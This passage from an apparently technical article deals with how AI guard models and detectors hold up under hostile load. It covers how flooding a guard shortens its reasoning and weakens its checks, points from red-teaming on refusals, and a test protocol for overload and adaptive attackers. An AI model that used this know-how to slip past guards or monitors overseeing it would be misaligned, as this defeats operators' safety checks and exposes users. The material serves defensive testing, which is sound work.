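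The result was also weaker for images. Zaremba and colleagues found that more reasoning helped a version of o1 classify images altered to fool another chatbot. On the same collection of images, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that this model still did far worse than on the unaltered versions, and that models with longer reasoning were less robust than models trained on altered images. Such adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and developers have to anticipate the kinds of change an attacker will make. But the extra computation happens during training, so the finished model need not take longer per request, which is a considerable advantage for a detector that may face a flood of requests.

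A shortage of computing power may make a detector easier to fool, but this is an inference that none of these studies tested. A guard that normally reasons at length might reason less when the queue grows, either because the operator designed it to or because it reaches a deadline. A flood of requests would then act as a "think less" attack on all of them at once. Zaremba and colleagues suggest watching for unusually short reasoning as a sign of that attack, but during an overload every request's reasoning would be short, so short reasoning would no longer be unusual.

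The red-teaming figures suggest that an attacker would need about half as many attempts if a flood pushed the guard from the highest of the five levels to the lowest. But that experiment tested whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests, and a guard's verdicts may respond differently to shorter reasoning.

Shortening a detector's reasoning can be a good response to overload, as can switching to a smaller model, because a weaker check on every request may catch more than a full check on half of them. The operator needs to know the detection rate at each reasoning length before the attack, and few operators would have a reason to measure it unless they tested for overload.

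### A test protocol

A test for hostile load should run the whole pipeline, from the arrival of a request to the block or alert, with the same hardware, deadlines and failure settings that will be used in service. For each request, the testers record whether the verdict came on time, late or not at all.

Testers first measure the computing time of single inputs. They send ordinary inputs of various lengths, record the average and 99th-percentile times, and then search for inputs that take longer. Their report should give the longest time found, compared with ordinary inputs of the same length, and the effort spent searching. A longer search may find a worse input, so the reported time is a lower limit on the true worst case.

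Next, the tester raises the load in steps past capacity. For the example detector, the steps might be 9,000, 10,000, 12,000 and 20,000 requests per second, followed by a return to 9,000 to time the recovery. The sending program has to keep to its schedule whatever the detector does. Many simple testing tools wait for one reply before they send the next request, so they slow down with the detector and never overload it. The traffic should arrive in bursts, and the simulated customers should retry as real ones do.

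Every load step needs known harmful requests mixed in with legitimate traffic and filler. Measuring a detection rate of 95% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 460 harmful requests. Measuring a rate near 50% with the same precision takes about 2,400, or 48 seconds at each load if they are sent at 50 per second. The share of filler that takes a lot of compute to process should vary too, because a detector that copes with lightweight filler may fail when a few percent of it is compute-heavy.

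The testers then act as an adaptive attacker. They know how the detector works, including its caps and its rule for skipping, and may change the timing, the number of senders and the mix of requests after each result. A defence that works against a fixed attack may fail against an adaptive one, as cleaning the images did in the GateDrain study.

How much the simulated attacker should know depends on where the detector is deployed. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that outsiders can't see a network detector's verdicts, which rules out many attacks that learn from thousands of trial queries. A test that allows those queries would overstate the danger to a passive monitor. A sender blocked by a guard model or bot scorer, however, learns its decision. Overload also needs less feedback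 than evasion, since a flood works even if the sender never learns a verdict. elShehaby and Matrawy found that regularly retraining a model made attacks on its accuracy less effective. Retraining may change which inputs are slow, so testers should measure processing time again after each update.

The results should separate harmful requests that the detector judged wrongly from those it judged too late or never inspected, because the remedies differ. Refused legitimate requests should likewise be split into false alarms and refusals caused by overload. Both sets of results belong in a table with a row for each load, because a single score would not show the load at which models A and B switch rank. Setting acceptable limits in advance also helps, such as at most 15% of harmful requests missed and 1% of customers refused at twice the normal peak.

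Published studies have done several parts of this.

| Study | System tested | Parts of the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail study in Gu and colleagues' survey | Language-model guardrails | Inputs that cost far more than usual |
| Artificial Analysis | Guard models | Accuracy and average time per request |
| *Performance Evaluation in High-Speed Networks by the Example of Intrusion Detection* | Two software network detectors | Several traffic speeds and attack rates |
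| Papadogiannakis and colleagues | Snort, with hand-written rules | Load past capacity, real attacks mixed in, missed alerts |
| Gu and colleagues on Bounded Escalation | Image classifier with a simulated queue | Costly inputs, a full queue, attackers who adapt, refused legitimate requests |

The study of Bounded Escalation is the most complete, but it reports accuracy rather than missed attacks because its classifier sorts everyday pictures, none of them harmful. Papadogiannakis and colleagues counted missed attacks under real overload, but their detector has no trained model. They also discussed an attacker who knows their cut-off, and argued that their detector could handle this but did not test it.

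An operator who rents a guard model can't run the whole protocol, because the vendor's quota would stop the test before the vendor's machines were busy. But the operator can replace the guard with a dummy that answers slowly or not at all, and see which requests the application lets through. This test needs no flood of traffic and little computing, and it would expose systems that report success when their filter never ran.
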